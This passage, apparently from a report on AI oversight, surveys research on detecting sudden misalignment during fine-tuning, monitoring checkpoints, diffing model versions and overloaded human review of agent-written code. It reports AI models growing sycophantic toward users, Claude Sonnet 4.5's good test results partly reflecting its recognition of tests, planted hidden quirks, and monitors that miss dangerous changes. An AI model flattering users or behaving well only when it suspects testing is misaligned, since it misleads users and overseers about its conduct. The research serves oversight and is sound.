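The best-known abrupt change is grokking, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic-like operations. The networks memorised their examples, but their accuracy on new ones stayed near chance until much later, when it jumped to almost perfect. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned a form of clock arithmetic. They found that its general method had formed gradually while its score on new problems stayed flat. So a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause that someone examining the network's internals could detect beforehand.

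Recent work has found sudden shifts during fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished model further on narrower data. These shifts matter for safety because of emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to express harmful views on unrelated subjects.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced this in GPT-4o and then tried it on 12 open models, testing about eight checkpoints from each 40-step run. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, stayed aligned until step 8 and then deteriorated sharply. Only two of the 12 models, both very large, showed the effect in both of their runs. Where it appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint, so stopping early would usually have avoided the problem with little loss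 in coding performance.

But it is hard to know in advance when to stop training. The two runs of Qwen3-235B differed only in their random settings, yet the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 in the first and step 12 in the second. A developer who used the first run to decide when to stop the second would have trained past its last safe checkpoint.

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested a 7-billion-weight model every two training steps. An AI judge scored its answers from 0 to 100 for "evil", meaning an active wish to harm or manipulate. When they trained the model on bad medical advice, the score began to climb at steps 14 to 16 and reached 31 or 47 by step 20, depending on how bad the advice was. The model started making things up at step 2, which they propose using as an early warning.

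The reported lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints cannot be the gap between the first warning and the first rise in the evil score, because that score was already rising by the seventh or eighth checkpoint. The warning would also have been a false alarm in mathematics, where training on wrong answers made the model invent things but barely changed its evil score.

Some apparent jumps come from the test rather than the model. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%. If a test gives credit only when all five digits of an answer are right, the score rises from 3% to 59%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) cite this kind of objection in *An Emergent Mirage* and add another from their own experiments. They trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and at first 40 safe examples seemed to correct it at once. But the safe answers were much longer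 than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

More frequent measurements can help separate real jumps from drift. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks a 360-million-weight model after each of 50 training steps. On one test sentence, the measured signal barely moved for nine steps and then jumped sharply, while on others it drifted.

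### What falls between checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the model learns to flatter users between steps 41,300 and 41,400. The checkpoint at step 41,000 shows no flattery and the one at step 42,000 shows plenty. The overseer can tell that something changed between the two checkpoints, but not exactly when, or whether the change took 100 steps or all 1,000. This makes the cause hard to trace, because the model may have seen a lot of different data in those 1,000 steps.

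Now suppose the flattery appears at step 41,300 and is gone by 41,400. The two checkpoints on either side look the same, and no amount of study will reveal what happened. If a temporary change lasts *d* steps, checkpoints are *s* steps apart, and the timing is random, then the chance that a checkpoint catches it is

$$P = \frac{d}{s} = \frac{100}{1{,}000} = 10\%$$

as long as *d* is smaller than *s*. To be sure of catching it, the developer would need a checkpoint every 100 steps. For a run as long as Pythia's, that means about 1,430 checkpoints instead of 143, and by the sampling theorem, tracing the shape of the change would take more still.

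Real models do change and change back. Ge and colleagues found that many of the features present in Pythia before training dropped suddenly around step 128 and then recovered. They could see this only because Pythia's developers had saved extra checkpoints early in training. If the developers had saved one only every 1,000 steps, there would have been no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000.

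Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, found a more dramatic case when they fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects. At a medium learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, all three models began making far more errors within the first few of 391 steps. Two recovered quickly and then learned the dialects. The loss, which developers usually watch, barely reflected how severe the increase in errors had been.

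However, lasting damage to the models' Mandarin may have been more important to catch than the collapse. The two models that recovered from the collapse also became worse at Mandarin, and stayed worse. Their Mandarin still got worse when Wang and colleagues altered the early steps so that the models skipped the collapse. Comparing any later checkpoint with the original model would have shown this damage.

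The choice of checkpoints can also change a study's conclusions. In their main analysis of Pythia-1B, He and colleagues classed 24% of readout features as fading early. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%.

Developers can save checkpoints more often where they expect rapid change, such as at the start of a run or after a switch to new data. If they kept the exact data order and settings, they could also go back to step 41,000 and rerun the next 1,000 steps, saving every ten. But they would first need a sign that this stretch is worth re-examining. The loss is a poor guide, and not only in speech models. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations.

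### Monitoring a run as it happens

A crosscoder is badly suited to live monitoring because it builds its shared code from all the checkpoints at once, so each new checkpoint would require fitting it again. A simpler approach is to choose directions before training and watch how far the model moves along them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues did this with persona vectors, directions that stand for character traits such as evil or sycophancy.

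Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extended the idea to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find a trait's direction, they gave the original model instructions that expressed the trait and others that contradicted it, then subtracted the average internal activity in one condition from that in the other. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculated

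$$\Delta s_t = (\bar{h}_{\text{now}} - \bar{h}_{\text{start}}) \cdot d_t$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activity and *d<sub>t</sub>* is the direction for trait *t*. The result is how far the model has moved along that trait since fine-tuning began. The comparison is always with the start, which guards against gradual drift.

A statistical model, fitted to earlier runs with known outcomes, turned the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%. Nghiem and colleagues tested it on 36 new runs with four models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous by the same 6% standard. They also tried monitors that read other signals:

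| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the internal change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The size of the change is a weak signal because harmless training can also change a model a lot. When Nghiem and colleagues trained Llama, one of the four models, on sensible advice about extreme sports, it changed 72% as much as it did with dangerous advice but hardly became misaligned. This may help explain why Rao and colleagues got discouraging results from a different internal signal. They looked for sharp turns in the path of the weight updates and found one in the first phase of training but none later. A sharp turn shows that training has changed direction, but doesn't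 show whether the model is becoming less honest.

Even the best monitor gave almost no advance notice. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm in four before the model's behaviour crossed the danger threshold, in 16 at the same checkpoint, and in four afterwards. The average lead was 0.4 steps. The monitor is useful mainly because, once fitted, it takes fewer resources than questioning the model at length at every checkpoint.

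A late alarm is less serious in training than in deployment. The developer can return to the previous checkpoint and lose ten steps of work, so it can usually still respond at any point before the model is released or starts doing real tasks.

Reading a model's internal activity can also reveal a shift that does not show in its answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. Using Nghiem and colleagues' code, he found that the internal readings moved steadily as the harmful share grew, while the model's answers looked normal until the share reached 90%. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the share rose, which suggests that the internal readings had detected a real change.

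These studies tested monitoring on research runs with fairly small open models, and none used an alarm to decide whether a run should continue. Nghiem and colleagues took readings throughout fine-tuning but used them to measure how well the monitor predicted behaviour. Kaplan took readings from models he had already fine-tuned, and Park and colleagues did not test whether acting on their warning sign would help. It is therefore unclear how well a live monitor would work while a laboratory trained its largest model.

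Moving a monitor to a new model is also difficult. The main version of Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint when they applied it unchanged to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and 16.4% after they refitted it to that model. Refitting did not make the monitor reliable if the model was already misaligned when fine-tuning began. It also requires new examples of training gone wrong, so a developer that replaces its models every few months would have to keep producing those examples.

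### Computing, labels and reading time

Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder for two checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight model takes 6 hours on one A100 (a data-centre chip), and a crosscoder for three takes 12. At 4 hours per checkpoint, 143 checkpoints would take about 570 hours and 1,430 would take about 5,700. A large company could afford this, but it covers only one layer of a small model. Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties with models above 7 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V3.1 has almost 100 times that many weights.

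Storage grows in the same way. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes, so 1,430 checkpoints need about 20 terabytes. The same number of checkpoints of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1 would need about 1,900 terabytes.

Human time is harder to get. One of Ge and colleagues' crosscoders had 98,304 features, and labelling them all at a minute each would take one person 205 eight-hour days. Bayazit and colleagues labelled only the ten features at each checkpoint that most affected a grammar task, and they acknowledge that the labels are partly subjective. They could narrow the list that far because they knew which ability they were studying. An overseer looking for unexpected changes can't narrow the list this way. Ge and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features, and AI could write labels too, but someone would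 still have to read them. If 1% of the features changed noticeably between two checkpoints, reading about those changes at a minute each would take about two working days.

The trait monitor reduces each checkpoint to seven numbers and a possible alarm, which a person can read at a glance, but it covers only the traits that someone thought to include. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to run fuller behavioural tests, and a developer could also use it to choose which checkpoints to study with a crosscoder. However, a new kind of fault that did not change any of the seven numbers would not prompt the tests or the crosscoder study.

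## Can overseers be told what changed between two versions of a model?

Before releasing a new version of a model, a developer tests it and compares the scores with the old version's. Each test targets a particular ability or fault, so the scores don't cover changes that nobody thought to test for. Programmers reviewing an update can use software that highlights the changed lines of code. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that people overseeing AI need an equivalent, because auditing a new model from scratch is like searching a million lines of code for unspecified flaws. Ideally, this kind of comparison, which researchers call model diffing, would give an overseer a short list of differences, including ones that nobody was looking for.

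### Updates that passed their tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), standard tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and early users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

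The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI responded quickly, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's users. The company had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

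Another change took months to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, the company investigated the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, but the level did not seem especially alarming.

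Mentions of creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked for the cause. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it. The reward that OpenAI had used to train the personality tended to favour answers with creature words, and the pattern had spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and showed the same pattern.

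Mentioning goblins is harmless, and easier to notice than most changes because the word is odd. If a model gradually became more willing to agree with a user's medical theory, the change would be harder to notice.

Developers also can't count on users to notice an unannounced update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked people online to match historical photographs using face-recognition search. Each person did eight searches, each using either a 2017 or a 2021 model, without being told which. Participants could not accurately tell the models apart, and they did not perform better with the newer one. In a companion study, ten regular users of a photo-identification site kept diaries for two weeks while switching between an old and a new model themselves. They knew there were two models but developed conflicting theories about how the models differed. Users of language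 models may get more clues than a list of faces provides, but they see only their own conversations.

### Comparing the answers

The simplest way to find unplanned differences is to give both versions the same varied questions and compare their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) automated this with language models in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Their method only requires sending prompts to each model, so outsiders can use it too.

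1. They took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and got an answer to each from both models.
2. For each pair of answers, another AI model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) listed the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. They replaced the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" counted as the same kind of difference. Software then grouped differences with similar meanings.
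4. Gemini summarised each group as one hypothesis that could be tested, such as "provides short and concise answers". The hypothesis was attributed to whichever model accounted for most of the differences in the group. If neither model accounted for at least 65%, they discarded the group.
5. They tested the hypotheses on answers to 500 new prompts. An AI judge saw each pair in random order and said which answer fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did. The judge did not know which model the hypothesis was about.

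Suppose the judge picks one of the answers for *m* of the *n* new prompts, and *k* of those picks match the hypothesis. Then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{m}{n} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{k}{m}$$

Frequency is how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy is how often it identifies the right model when it does. The judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. Kempf and colleagues keep the two figures separate because a combined score can hide an important difference. One such score gives 0.1 both to a behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model, and to one that appears in every case but identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

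The method saves a great deal of reading. If each answer is 300 words long, the 1,000 pairs contain 600,000 words, which would take a person about 42 hours to read at 238 words per minute. Forty hypotheses of 25 words each would take about four minutes.

### What the comparison found and missed

Kempf and colleagues compared a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview and found undocumented differences. The preview used more tables and headings, and its style was less narrative. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

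They also tried the method on a Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice to make it misaligned. These are some of the differences it reported, with ratings from three AI models of how interesting each would be if true, from 1 to 5:

| Model | Reported difference | Frequency | Accuracy | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini preview | Uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 1.0 |
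| Gemini preview | Uses headings and clear sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 1.67 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 3.33 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 2.67 |

The harmful advice came up in only 17 of the 500 test pairs, but each time the judge picked the fine-tuned model. Someone who read 20 pairs at random would have had about an even chance of seeing no examples. Automation is valuable here, but the overseer still has to recognise that this line of the report matters more than the others. Harmful advice would come last if the report ranked Qwen's differences by frequency, and below made-up facts if it ranked them by interest. Another method described the harmful advice in different words, and the same AI raters gave that version 4.33.

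The Gemini comparison is closer to what an overseer would face, but the method's hypotheses were 63.4% accurate on average, compared with more than 87% for the models that researchers had deliberately altered. Changes between real versions may be subtler, or may depend more on the question asked.

Researchers trained a Gemma model to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Neither the method nor the alternative, which looks for sparse autoencoder features in the text of the answers, detected this assumption. Both revealed side effects of the training instead, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

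The assumption that the user is a woman does appear when someone asks the model what to wear to a wedding, but when Kempf and colleagues later searched the 1,000 WildChat prompts, they found only 57 that seemed likely to bring it out. They collected 200 answers to each of these from both models, and the original model assumed a female user about as often as the altered one. The AI judge was also inconsistent. It classed one answer as assuming a woman and another as neutral, although both contained the phrase "especially for women".

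A comparison of answers therefore depends on which questions are asked, though it is much less narrow than a test. An overseer could add prompts about clothes, health or money, but would first have to suspect a change in one of those areas. Kempf and colleagues can check whether a reported difference is real, but they can't measure how many differences their method missed, and they do not recommend it as a complete safety audit.

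### Comparing features

A hidden assumption may be easier to find in a model's internal activity than in its answers. With a crosscoder trained on both versions, an overseer could examine only the features that seem unique to the new one.

The penalty on the lengths of a crosscoder's directions can also make an old concept look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens. If a concept is present but weak in the old model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. The crosscoder can also represent one concept with different features in the two models, so the concept appears to vanish from one and emerge in the other.

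To check a supposedly new feature, they took its contribution in the new model and found the multiple of it, β, that best matched each model's activity. They then calculated

$$\nu = \frac{\beta_{\text{old}}}{\beta_{\text{new}}}$$

A ν close to 0 means the feature is new, while a value of 0.9 means the old model already had it at almost the same strength. Minder and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after it was trained to chat. A standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, and most of them failed this check.

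Dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest features in each batch of text largely fixed the problem. Most features that the new crosscoder marked as unique passed, including one for false statements by the user and several for refusing requests. But the features still left out much of what had changed. Substituting the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model's activity closed only 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole answers.

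Crosscoders can also miss a change because it is small. Most of the activity they learn to rebuild is common to both models, so a rare difference has little effect on their training. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that rewards rebuilding the difference itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}) - \sum_i f_i \,(d_{i,\text{new}} - d_{i,\text{old}}) \right\rVert^2$$

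The sum leaves out the features reserved for what the models share. The researchers tested this on ten models that had each been given a known quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word to conceal. They examined only the three features that stood out most in each model, few enough for a person to study properly. Across the ten models, they found features that strengthened or weakened the planted behaviour when turned up or down. But the researchers already knew each model's quirk, and an overseer would not.

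### Models with different architectures

A new version may also have a different architecture (arrangement of layers and connections). Its activity may then be a list of a different length from the old model's, so nobody can simply subtract one from the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied crosscoders to this problem in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They divided the features into a shared set and a separate set for each model, and rebuilt each model's activity using only the shared set and its own. This stops the crosscoder from forcing everything into shared features.

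The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that had no counterpart in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. They found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They had expected the political features because of earlier work, but not the copyright one.

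Most of the features unique to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, and if 5% were set aside for single models, spending a minute reading about each of those features would take almost 14 eight-hour days. Jiralerspong and Bricken used AI-written explanations to pick out the potentially worrying ones, then tested those by turning them up or down. They also repeated the crosscoder's training with different random settings and different numbers of features set aside. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and American exceptionalism in four, but some narrower political features appeared in only two or three.

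Anthropic suggests that a tool like this might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. That is possible but untested, because the researchers had not yet applied the method to frontier models. The method also worked poorly in early experiments that compared a model with its own fine-tuned version, and the GPT-4o update was probably more like that than like a comparison of Llama with Qwen. Even a clear warning might not have stopped the release, since OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts.

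### A comparison in use

Anthropic compared the internals of different versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, though with a simpler tool and a single architecture. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company trained one sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from late in the model's development, after its initial training on text. After checking that the autoencoder also worked on other snapshots, Anthropic used it to see which features had become more active between an early snapshot and the final model.

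On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had increased most. This suggested that the model had become more likely to represent the tests as artificial. Its answers in one set of 100 scenarios also suggested this, because more than 80% of them mentioned that it might be facing a test. The model never misbehaved in that set.

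To see whether the suspicion explained the good behaviour, Anthropic suppressed features and other directions related to it. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios, while suppressing random features had no such effect. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%, so the new model still seemed somewhat better. But its perfect score had overstated the improvement, which an overseer could not have known from the scores alone.

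Anthropic also exaggerated the differences between versions to make them easier to see. It combined the two versions' scores for each possible next token:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

If the old version gives a word a score of 2 and the new one gives it 3, setting α to 1 raises it to 4. When Anthropic generated text from the amplified scores, the model mentioned being tested more often and earlier. It was also blunter with users who had their facts wrong, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it to be less sycophantic. Amplification lets people read an exaggerated version of a change that might otherwise be too rare or faint to notice. A later Anthropic system card also included a section on model diffing.

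### Small updates add up

A report on the latest update can be accurate and still hide a large change. Suppose a developer releases 20 updates, each of which makes the model flatter users 2% more often than the version before. The total increase is

$$1.02^{20} - 1 \approx 0.49$$

or 49%. If the developer investigates any change above 5%, the result depends on which version it uses for comparison:

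| Update | Change from the previous version | Change from the original version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 2% | 22% |
| 20 | 2% | 49% |

A comparison with the previous version never raises an alarm, while a comparison with the original raises one at the third update.

A stricter threshold would not solve this, because small changes are hard to measure. If the model flatters users in 10% of answers, a 2% increase takes it to 10.2%. On 500 prompts that is one more flattering answer, which could easily be chance. To tell the difference from chance, the developer would need roughly 180,000 answers from each version. After 20 such updates the rate is 14.9%, or about 24 more flattering answers in 500, which an ordinary test has a reasonable chance of detecting.

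The 49% figure holds only if every update pushes in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower flattery by 2%, the typical change after 20 updates would be only about 9%. But a developer that keeps using the same rewards may well push the same way each time, which is roughly why mentions of goblins increased over several versions of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also trained on text that earlier models had written, which reinforced the habit.

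Small changes between versions can add up unnoticed, so overseers should compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous one. Outsiders should save the reference model's answers, because the developer may withdraw the model. They should also keep the prompts and the judging method the same. If a new AI judge replaces the old one, it should score the saved answers too, or a change in the judge could look like a change in the model.

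A fixed reference becomes less convenient with age. After two years of improvements, the list of differences from the original may be too long to read, and most will be intentional. The overseer could then review the whole change since the old reference and, if it is acceptable, adopt a newer one. If the developer updates the reference automatically with every release, it no longer provides the protection of a fixed reference.

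The reference version also has faults, and a new version that matches it will share them. Checking the new version against a written standard can help find them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update. OpenAI could have checked the update against the spec without having an earlier version that got this right, but it would have needed a test for sycophancy, which it added to its release process only afterwards.

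### Whether reports improve decisions

None of these studies tested whether people who had to approve or block a model made better decisions when given a report. Kempf and colleagues used AI models to judge whether the differences were real and how interesting they were. The crosscoder studies show that researchers can find and control features, usually when they have plenty of time and a good idea of what matters. In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a comparison changed how the company interpreted a test result, but no second team interpreted the result without the comparison.

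*I Don't Think So* (2021) describes an experiment that researchers could adapt. Participants watched short videos of two AI agents and chose the one they thought performed better. Some saw moments where the agents would have acted differently, and others saw highlights of each agent separately. The experimenters knew which agent was better, so they could score the choices. The agents were small and did tasks such as driving in a simulator, which are much easier to judge by eye than a language model's behaviour across thousands of subjects.

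For language models, researchers could plant a harmful change in some updates and only harmless ones in others. Reviewers would have an hour to approve or block each update. Half the reviewers would see only the usual test scores, and the other half would also get a difference report. The harmless updates would show whether a long list of differences makes people block everything. Researchers could also vary where the harmful change appears in the list. If reviewers catch it on the first line but miss it on the thirtieth, they have run out of attention, and a more complete report would make that worse.

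## What happens to human review when AI agents produce more work?

Reviewers who run out of attention partway through one report will struggle more if the reports keep coming. In the earlier example, a team's agents submit 60 code changes a day and its reviewers can properly examine 40. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after about three months (60 working days) a new change will wait 30 working days for review. By then the surrounding code may have changed so much that the new change no longer fits.

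The team could slow the agents down or hire more reviewers. If it does neither, the reviewers have to skip some changes or spend less time on each, and both reduce the share of errors they catch:

$$\text{share caught} = \text{coverage} \times \text{detection rate}$$

Coverage is the share of faulty changes that a reviewer looks at. The detection rate is the share of those reviewed changes that the reviewer recognises as faulty.

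Suppose a careful review takes 12 minutes and detects 60% of faults. If the reviewers carefully review 40 of the 60 changes, chosen at random, they catch two-thirds of 60%, or 40% of all faults. In the same time, they could review all 60 changes for 8 minutes each. That would be better only if an 8-minute review detects more than 40% of faults, which the team would have to measure. The reviewers can also catch more faults in the same time if they can guess which changes are risky. For example, if the 40 changes they choose contain 90% of the faults, they catch 54% of all faults.

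When AI agents produce more work, the number of faults that get past human review can grow faster than the output. Suppose one change in 20 is faulty. If a team produces 30 changes a day and reviewers read them all carefully, catching 60% of the faults, 0.6 faulty changes a day get through. If agents raise output to 60 changes a day and reviewers catch 40% of the faults, 1.8 get through. Missed faults triple when output doubles, even though the agents are no more error-prone than people were and the reviewers read more than before.

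### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized business-software company through a surge like this. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who had used the tools and when.

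The company reached the target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests that month, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025.

AI may not explain the whole increase, because the early adopters were already unusually productive. The study by He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with their own earlier record, and with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when someone started using the tools, then kept rising as they used them more. The main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 by the end of the study. Two stricter methods found smaller effects that could be due to chance, but these methods tend to understate a benefit that grows with use.

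Whatever the cause, the reviewers had more to read. The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them by the end of the period. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the pull requests were also longer.

| | Before the target | End of the study |
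|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People did more substantive reviewing than before, though these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310. People commented on about 65 of those, up from 39. But they approved about 150 without comment, up from 50, and about 99 had no human review at all, up from 11. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read every line and found nothing to object to. Still, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

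Much as expected from the arithmetic, the 90th-percentile time for pull requests to go from first commit to merge rose during 2025, peaking at about 66 hours. It then fell because the company sent more work around human reviewers, and late in the study it began approving some pull requests automatically. Among pull requests that received a substantive human review, the 90th-percentile time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

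### Why reverts stayed flat

If weaker review lets more faults through, we would expect developers to undo more changes, which they do with pull requests called reverts. At this company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The number of reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level, but the total number of pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times.

One explanation is that much of the human review had been unnecessary. Before the surge, people approved half of all pull requests without comment, so removing some of those approvals may have done little harm. The AI reviewers may also have caught some of the problems that people would have caught.

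But the code may have faults that no one has noticed yet. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. A security hole or a confusing design can go unnoticed for years, and much of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended. If fewer people read the code, there are also fewer chances to notice a fault.

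Developers may also be repairing faulty changes instead of reverting them, since an agent can write a fix quickly. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, more than pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They classified pull requests mainly by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which may account for part of the rise.

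They also checked whether authors had to fix bugs after merging AI-written changes. In the week after merging one, an author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than after merging other changes. But the likelihood of opening a new feature there rose by almost as much, which suggests that authors were busier rather than that the code was worse. The test would miss a fault that a colleague fixed or one that was found a month later.

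A sudden collapse in quality would probably have shown up somewhere in these figures, and He and colleagues conclude only that there was none. The figures cannot show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. The company could find out whether they were by having engineers carefully examine a random sample of merged changes that nobody had read.

Even if that sample turned out to be clean, the company would have lost some of what its programmers learn about the system by reading each other's changes. A count of reverts does not measure that knowledge. Oversight requires people who understand the system as well as correct code, so it can decline even while the code remains correct.

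### Approving without looking

Reviewers see pull requests when the work is finished, but many coding agents also prompt for approval along the way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally did this by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

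According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Almost all the commands may be harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the figure alone does not show inattention. Users push back more on bigger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, though people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

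Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The command would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. In terms of the formula, coverage was 100% and the detection rate was 13.6%.

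Anthropic published these results to support replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had little to lose, and people may take more care with their own files. Testers who had already seen 50 requests may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands on real projects, they would still miss more than half.

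Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer's operating system).

People who let AI agents act without approval may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. As The Decoder reports, new users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This may be a better use of their attention, but the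 figures do not measure whether they interrupt at the right moments.

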